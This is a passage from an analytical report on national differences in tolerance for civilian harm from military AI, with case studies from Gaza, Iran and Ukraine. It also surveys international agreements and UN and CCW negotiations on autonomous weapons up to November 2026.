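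This is the strongest evidence here of a real difference in values, or at least in military culture. American and Israeli officers learn the same rule of proportionality and read about the same attack, but the Israelis accepted fewer deaths. But Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who wrote a response to the study, suggests that participants estimated the military advantage differently. An Israeli officer might have imagined a militia's command post that would be running again within a week, while an American imagined the headquarters of a large army.

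The Israeli officers' restraint also contrasts with the hawkishness of the Israeli public. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they asked different people different questions. But they show why it is misleading to talk about "Israeli values" as if the country had a single set that engineers could build into a system.

Legal judgements can also rest on strategic beliefs. Dill and Sagan (2025), in *Creeds and Contestation*, argue that the United States now accepts that the law of war governs nuclear weapons, but interprets distinction and proportionality in light of "unproven, but widely held" beliefs about what deterrence requires. The United States disputes interpretations that most others accept, partly to accommodate those beliefs, and so keeps certain targets on its list. If they are right, the seemingly ethical disagreement between Washington and its critics is partly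 about what would deter an enemy.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Armies with identical values would still behave differently if their officers trusted software to different degrees. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied trust in AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser and could change their answers after hearing the advice. They were members of the public, but Horowitz and Kahn chose the task because fairly junior personnel do it and it requires no special outlook on world politics.

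People's prior knowledge of AI strongly affected how much they relied on its advice. Those with the least background were slightly inclined to reject the advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also paid more attention to an adviser, human or artificial, when it was described as highly competent.

An ally whose staff have just taken a two-day course on a targeting system might defer to it more than an ally whose staff have never seen it or have used it for years. An observer could easily mistake this for a national difference in respect for human judgement, even though more training would remove the difference.

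### Gaza

Behaviour in war is harder to fake than survey answers, though the facts are also harder to establish. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the afternoon of 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike in Gaza. In earlier rounds of fighting, the newspaper said, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and only rarely ten or more. It also reported that commanders tightened the limits again within months.

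That account is based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, many of them anonymous. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack and said its forces had complied with the law.

The evidence on AI is thinner. The *+972* report on the Lavender software relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a check on a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If both figures are correct, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It says officers assess each target individually and do not attack if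 they expect excessive harm.

The two accounts agree on a limit of roughly 20, and the better documented one strongly suggests that the danger Israel faced, or how its commanders perceived it, drove the change. The change came within hours, by one o'clock, which is too fast for a society to have revised its view of civilian life. In the formula for the engagement threshold, fear of further attacks raises M, the harm from sparing a real threat, so an army can tolerate more mistakes without valuing civilians any less. Anger is the other obvious explanation, and the findings on retribution make it hard to dismiss. Nobody can tell from the order alone how much of the change came from fear and how much from anger.

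### Iran and Ukraine

Jungherr and colleagues summarise press reports that AI helped select targets in the American strikes against Iran in 2026 and let US forces hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. They cite a *Washington Post* article of 4 March whose headline calls Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign. Five days earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Japan's defence ministry reached a similar conclusion about speed from its own study of the war.

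These accounts are better evidence of how fast the campaign moved than of what the officers checked. They don't establish that software proposed the school in Minab as a target, and outdated intelligence seems to have caused the strike there. The Pentagon responded that it has a strong record of complying with the law of war, but this concerns the legality of its conduct in general and does not address the role of AI.

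The American case also differs from the Israeli one in its timing. The Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme and lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force in 2025, before the war with Iran. Those decisions followed an election rather than a sudden attack on the United States, which suggests a change of leadership as a third explanation, besides national values and national interests. Voters choose a president for many reasons, so the result doesn't show that Americans had come to care less about foreign civilians.

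Jungherr and colleagues cite reporting that autonomous drones and ground robots have become important in the war in Ukraine and provide a tactical advantage. Claims that a drone selected a person on its own are harder to confirm, because outsiders seldom know whether an operator had already chosen the target.

Both sides in that war are moving towards weapons that need less human help. Their governments describe their values in opposite terms, but their drones face the same jamming and both armies are short of people, so the shift looks much more like the effect of circumstances than of ethics. Values might show more clearly in whom each side sends the drones to attack, which can't be inferred from how autonomous the drones are.

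### How far the Chinese answers can be trusted

The most consistent national difference in the surveys is unusually high support in China, which both Jungherr and colleagues and Rosendorf and colleagues found. Pollsters also have most reason to doubt the Chinese results. Horowitz and Kahn could survey only urban adults in China and Russia, and the nine-country survey reached only internet users. People in a state that punishes dissent may also give answers they consider safe. Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64.

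But caution alone does not explain the results very well. Beijing's official line is that humans must control weapons, so a nervous respondent might well reject a fully autonomous one. In 2018, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents told Ipsos they opposed such weapons. The Taiwanese, who can criticise their government freely, gave similar ratings in 2026, and almost as few of them said they couldn't assess the question. Some respondents may still have approved of anything they associated with their own army.

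A list experiment is a partial remedy. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "an AI system should never kill without a human decision". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers learn this without any individual revealing an opinion on it. The method needs large samples, and a pollster in China would still need permission to run the survey.

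Even a perfect survey of the Chinese public would provide little evidence about the officers who write the PLA's rules. The comparison of officers covers only the United States and Israel, and there are few reports from inside the PLA like those journalists obtained in Israel. Confident statements about Chinese military values therefore rest mostly on official papers, which governments write for an audience.

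For the other countries, the surveys best show what people share, because everyone answered the same questions. The officers' answers are closer to real decisions, though they are about two hypothetical attacks. Conduct in war has real stakes, but armies face different enemies, so a difference in conduct is weak evidence of a difference in values unless the armies face similar danger. Where the three kinds of evidence overlap, they support differences in the dangers countries face, their leadership and their faith in technology more than a deep divide over whether civilian lives matter. The main exception is the gap between American and Israeli officers.

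### Telling values from interests

Kremnitzer suggests that before a strike, commanders should ask how many of their own civilians they would think it acceptable for the enemy to kill for a similar military advantage. The question would also make a good experiment. If an officer accepts 50 deaths among the enemy's civilians and 5 among her own, the danger and the advantage are the same in both cases, so the factor of ten measures how much more she values her compatriots. Researchers could compare that factor across armies without first deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

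They could then vary the danger by asking officers from several countries to judge the same strike twice, once in a distant war and once with their own cities under fire. In the invented example at the start, both armies accepted four times as many deaths when under attack, which is the effect of the threat. B accepted twice as many as A in either situation, which is the difference that remains between the countries. A third version could tell officers how often the targeting software is wrong, to separate their values from their trust in the machine. The researchers would also have to state what destroying the headquarters would achieve, so that officers didn't each assume something different.

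Governments would probably be reluctant to publish the results, since an enemy who knew how many civilian deaths an army would accept could shield its own headquarters with more civilians than that. But outsiders can learn something from what states do when a danger passes. In 2025 Finland gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. If it rejoined after some years of secure peace, its departure would look like a response to danger, whereas staying out would suggest either that its view of the weapon had changed or that it had never thought the ban worth much.

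## What states have agreed so far, and where agreement stopped

Most governments, including ones with very different views on the use of force, have agreed in one text or another that the law of war applies to military AI, that humans remain responsible for its use, and that armed forces should test it. By December 2026 they had not agreed on a new binding rule. The table lists the main texts in order, with votes given as for, against and abstaining. A dash marks an unconfirmed position.

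| Text | Date | Support | United States | Russia | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles | November 2019 | All parties, by consensus | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | None |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Nearly 60 states | Author | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | None |
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | Over 50 states | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | None |
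| General Assembly on autonomous weapons (78/241) | December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Recommendation |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | Over 60 states | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | None |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons (79/62) | December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Not against | Recommendation |
| General Assembly on military AI (79/239) | December 2024 | About 160 for | For | Against | Not against | Recommendation |
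| General Assembly on autonomous weapons (80/57) | December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Not against | Recommendation |
| General Assembly on military AI (80/58) | December 2025 | Large majority, 5 against | Against | Against | Not against | Recommendation |
| REAIM Pathways to Action | February 2026 | 35 states at the summit, later 45 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | None |
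| CCW expert group's report | September 2026 | Consensus | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | None |
| First Committee on autonomous weapons | October 2026 | 163 for | — | — | — | Recommendation |
| CCW mandate for 2027 and 2028 | November 2026 | Consensus | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Left open for the future instrument |

### Principles that everyone could accept

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW parties discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, and risk assessment is part of design and testing. Some of the principles reassured reluctant governments, such as the one against holding back civilian technology.

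The 2019 text refers to the human role only as "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life. The phrase covers both an officer who confirms every target and one who launches a drone to operate for a week, so Austria and Russia could both accept it without changing their plans.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers all military AI, including decision-support systems such as the trench software. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to review whether new weapons are lawful, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

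The declaration's current status is uncertain. Washington does not appear to have renounced it, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* uses the past tense to describe the declaration's work helping other countries build expertise, and suggests that the REAIM summits could take over some of that work. The other endorsing states can still follow the declaration without American leadership. Losing the meetings would probably hurt them more than losing the text, because a small defence ministry learns more about testing a drone from engineers who have done it than from a written recommendation to test it.

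### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea built up the REAIM summits as a forum for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. A government that dislikes the final text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so. A REAIM text can therefore be more detailed than a CCW one, though the added detail may lose it supporters.

More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's Call to Action in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed the Pathways to Action at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. RSIS counted 40 endorsements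 three weeks later, and an undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. The often-quoted figure of 35 is therefore out of date, but support is still well below that for the Seoul Blueprint.

A government that did not sign may still support limits on military AI. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on Spain's list of signatories, but eight months later all three proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, Ukraine, Britain and France are on the list.

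The 2026 REAIM text covers much more than weapons. It invites states to assess risks before using a system, test each system for defined uses, and train operators in its limits. It says armed forces should keep records that let investigators trace what happened, and it encourages each government to name an official responsible for military AI. States may also share information about their policies, hold joint exercises and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The text also warns that artificial general intelligence could arrive before methods for checking it are ready.

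Endorsing states agree that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". If the two armies in the trench example had followed this text, they would have tested the software for a defined use and taught their officers about its white-flag rule. The French and American officers would then have discovered their disagreement before the battle, but they would still have had to settle it themselves, because the text does not address who counts as having surrendered.

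The text contains no prohibitions, and the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the situation, the operator's fatigue, and the risks and benefits. An expert commission set up through the summits had made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two of them in the final text. The other three were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the absence of the last two partly to the cost of new international bodies.

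It is unclear why the United States and China stayed out. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their enemies do.

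The US position more likely reflects the Trump administration's objection to international governance of military AI, even when voluntary, than the text's content alone. Legal reviews, testing and training were all in the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote. China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text and prefers to handle the subject in UN forums, where it has a larger role in drafting.

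### What the General Assembly votes measure

The Arms Control Association explains that treaty supporters turned to the General Assembly when Russian and American opposition blocked them in Geneva, because the Assembly decides by majority. The Assembly's resolutions on this subject are recommendations. The First Committee votes on each draft in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December.

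Comparing totals from the two stages can give a false impression of a trend, because more states may be present for one vote than for the other. In 2024, the total rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in favour only at the second stage, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The table therefore shows the two stages separately for the autonomous weapons resolutions.

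| Year | For, in the First Committee | For, in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 | — |

The final totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's voting records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, 2025). The 2026 figure of 163 appears in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and in Løvold's newsletter article *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), which dates the vote to 29 October. Stop Killer Robots and Løvold both favour a treaty, but they would have little reason to misreport a public vote. Support at the committee stage in 2026 was higher than in 2025 and almost the same as in 2023, so the votes show broad and steady support rather than growing support.

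The UN General Assembly also requested less than a treaty in its resolutions. In 2023 it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Two years later it called on CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that while believing that negotiations were many years away.

The important change among the opponents is that the United States voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, after voting for those in 2023 and 2024. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five opponents in the committee in 2023, and China and Israel among those abstaining.

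American votes on military AI in general changed in the same way. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN resolutions in 2024 and 2025, partly to bring ideas from the REAIM summits to more countries. The United States supported the first but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing the second, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global system of governance. The 2025 resolution provided for three days of discussion in 2026 and a summary for the next General Assembly.

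### How the expert group's draft became weaker

In 2023 CCW parties told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to draft the contents of a document before anyone knew whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or a manual. A government that feared a treaty could join the drafting without conceding that there should be one.

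The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. In the December 2025 version, part of the definition of an autonomous weapon was still in square brackets, meaning it was unsettled. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so states could reopen any paragraph in the last week, even if nobody had objected to it for a year.

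The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations". A few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute, and the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. *The Washington Post* reported, according to Tan, that it was the United States and Russia that got safeguards removed.

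The report still contained more than the 2019 principles. In den Bosch listed a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. He called this "a monumental result". Another provision requires users to be able to understand how the weapon will probably behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

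The requirement for control and human judgement goes further than anything in the other agreed texts, but its purpose is to ensure compliance with existing law. A government that thinks a launch order is enough to comply could say it meets the requirement. Russia joined the consensus, then repeated at the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own form of control.

The group recommended that the November conference endorse its text and decide by consensus on further work. Britain and China welcomed the report. Austria argued that only a mandate to negotiate, not another mandate to discuss, would resolve the remaining disputes.

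### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending in a draft protocol. His timetable ran a year longer than the seven-state plan for 25 days in 2027. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed Schialer's timetable early in the conference week, and that a dozen states also supported the faster plan.

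When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, including who could speak, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The European Union was one of the observers, and Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had predicted that the dispute could take up a day or more. At the 2024 annual meeting, Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that the delegates met informally instead.

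When the parties reached the mandate itself, they weakened it in stages. The table follows Løvold's account of the drafts.

| Time | What the draft mandate provided for |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
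| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The expert group now has two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties will choose between the two only after the drafting is finished.

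The November mandate to "elaborate" an "instrument" does not commit states to a binding treaty, despite the overnight argument over the word "elaborate". A government that wants a voluntary handbook can take part in the two years of drafting without contradicting its own position. A 2019 General Assembly resolution sponsored by Russia also used the word "elaborate" when it set up a committee on cybercrime. That committee produced a binding treaty, but its resolution had specifically called for a convention.

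The parties have given the group a more specific task over time. In 2021 they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations documents. In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they again used the word "elaborate", this time for the instrument itself.

### How one objection could decide the wording

Consensus in the CCW means that no party formally objects. A party can let a text it dislikes pass, but a single objection can block it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule.

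Under consensus, the party willing to accept the least limits what all the others can agree. Suppose each of the 128 parties has a strongest mandate it will accept, on a scale from 0 (no mandate) to 10 (a mandate to negotiate a treaty with firm prohibitions). If 100 parties will accept up to 9, another 27 up to 6, and one only up to 2, a majority vote could produce a 9, but consensus can produce at most a 2. Even if the supporters win over all 27 parties in the middle group, the limit stays at 2 unless the last party changes its position.

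The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, which further weakened the supporters' position. Without an agreement, the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons. A delegation that thought a weak mandate was better than none therefore had a reason to give way at three in the morning, while Russia, which was content with existing law, could wait.

Russia may have accepted a mandate at all because it also stood to lose if the talks collapsed. In September its delegate had said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A collapse would have given the treaty's supporters a strong reason to leave and negotiate without Russia. A mandate that kept them in Geneva, where Russia could veto the result, was probably better for Moscow than a collapse.

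The United States could benefit from the same rule without being the last to object. It favoured voluntary norms and had helped to weaken the text in September, but Russia refused the decisive words in the final hours. Outsiders can't tell whether American diplomats would have blocked "negotiate" if Russia had accepted it.

One advantage of the consensus rule is that the states that build most of these weapons would have at least acquiesced in any protocol adopted under it. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so even a unanimous text might not restrict them. The CCW's record is also discouraging, with no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites *The Guardian*. Its parties agreed a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

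### What the texts share and what they leave out

The next table compares four of the agreed texts. For the last one, it follows the chair's description.

| Subject | CCW principles, 2019 | Political Declaration, 2023 | REAIM Pathways, 2026 | CCW expert report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law applies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans remain responsible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing or risk measures | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | Yes |
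| Definition of an autonomous weapon | No | Only a short description of autonomy | No | Yes, for the CCW's purposes |
| Human role in using force | "Human-machine interaction" | Appropriate care and human judgement | "Appropriate" involvement | Control and human judgement, to comply with the law |
| Covers decision-support systems | No | Yes | Yes | Largely no |
| Binding | No | No | No | No |

States repeat the first three points because they give up little by doing so. A government that already accepts humanitarian law loses nothing by repeating that it applies. Few generals want an untested weapon that might attack their own troops. Human responsibility also suits governments that want to use autonomous weapons. Israel, for example, holds that such weapons are acceptable because a commander is responsible for their use.

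The shared points also leave each state free to set its own threshold for attacking. The strict, middle and lax states from the threshold example could endorse all four texts and still attack at probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, complains that states have no shared framework for assessing the dangers of military AI. Such a framework could at least require the three states to report their error rates in the same way, even if they still disagreed about which rate was acceptable.

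The definition is the clearest advance. India had called a treaty premature partly because there was no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and by September 2026 the expert group had accepted a common description. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News. The description applies only within the CCW, so a state could use a different one in its own policy. But the lack of a definition is no longer a good reason to object to a treaty.

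### Whether this counts as progress

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, and his foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate mandate for a treaty. In den Bosch made a similar case for the September report, saying that the concessions were part of a continuing process. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) had warned earlier in the year that a "ban or bust" view of the talks could hide points on which states already agree. One such point is the requirement of control and human judgement, which someone who read only the November headlines might miss.

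Shared wording can also have practical effects without being law. A defence ministry buying its first autonomous drone may have no policy of its own and could copy the REAIM provisions on testing and training into the contract. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, though it would be worth doing because the countries most likely to benefit are those whose votes get little attention.

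Critics judge the texts by whether they restrict anyone. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the November result "an empty agreement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on the negotiating framework itself.

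None of the texts in the first table clearly forbids the drone that searches a town for anyone holding a rifle. A commander who launched it would have to comply with humanitarian law, remain responsible, and use a tested weapon, but her own government probably required all of this already. The requirement of control and human judgement would not clearly stop her either, because her state could say that she met it by choosing the town.

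The critics have the better case on restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026 the United States went from supporting the General Assembly's resolutions to opposing them, fewer states endorsed the REAIM text, and negotiators removed safeguards from the Geneva draft. The supporters are right that governments have become better at describing the problem together. Governments understand each other's positions in more detail than they did in 2019, and a future negotiation could start from a draft. But better drafting does not make up for governments being less willing to accept limits than they were two years ago.

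### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about limits would have to pursue them elsewhere. One option would still use the convention, since Article 8 allows a majority of its parties (65) to call a conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.

That majority is not secure, because two changes of mind would end it. The 66 parties had said only that they were ready to negotiate, not that they would call a conference over Russian and American objections. The convention also requires such a conference to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could argue that new protocols therefore need consensus too, which would restore their veto.

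Support for a treaty also shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. In principle, 130 states favour a binding instrument. At the midpoint of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. About 70 had accepted the draft as a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An organiser of talks outside the CCW would be safest planning on the smallest figure.

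The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, and the Arms Trade Treaty shows how a vote can overcome a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020, so a major power that does not support a text at first may accept it later.

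The precedent is imperfect, because the Arms Trade Treaty was complete when it was vetoed. States have only a set of elements on autonomous weapons, and the latest version is weaker than many of them want. They could return to the December 2025 draft, which has more detailed limits, but they would have to turn its recommendations into obligations and settle the dispute over weapons that target people. The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons three weeks before the Geneva conference ended, so the next regular opportunity to propose a negotiating mandate in the committee is autumn 2027.

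A group of governments could instead start talks without a UN mandate. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* compares the present to the period before the landmine ban. In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to draft the landmine treaty, and they signed it 14 months later. If talks on autonomous weapons moved as quickly, they could finish before the CCW group does in 2028. The host would first have to decide whether to write a strong text for perhaps 70 states or a milder one that might attract 130.

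States could negotiate in a separate conference while still taking part in the CCW talks in Geneva, as many did over landmines. Progress outside the CCW might even make Russia and the United States more flexible within it, since they could not veto a standard that their customers and allies might adopt. But small foreign ministries have few arms-control specialists and would struggle to staff two sets of meetings.

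Any of these treaty routes could leave out decision-support systems. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that middle powers should continue the REAIM process whether or not the United States and China take part. RSIS suggests that a fourth summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice rather than producing another declaration, although the third ended with no sign that another would follow.
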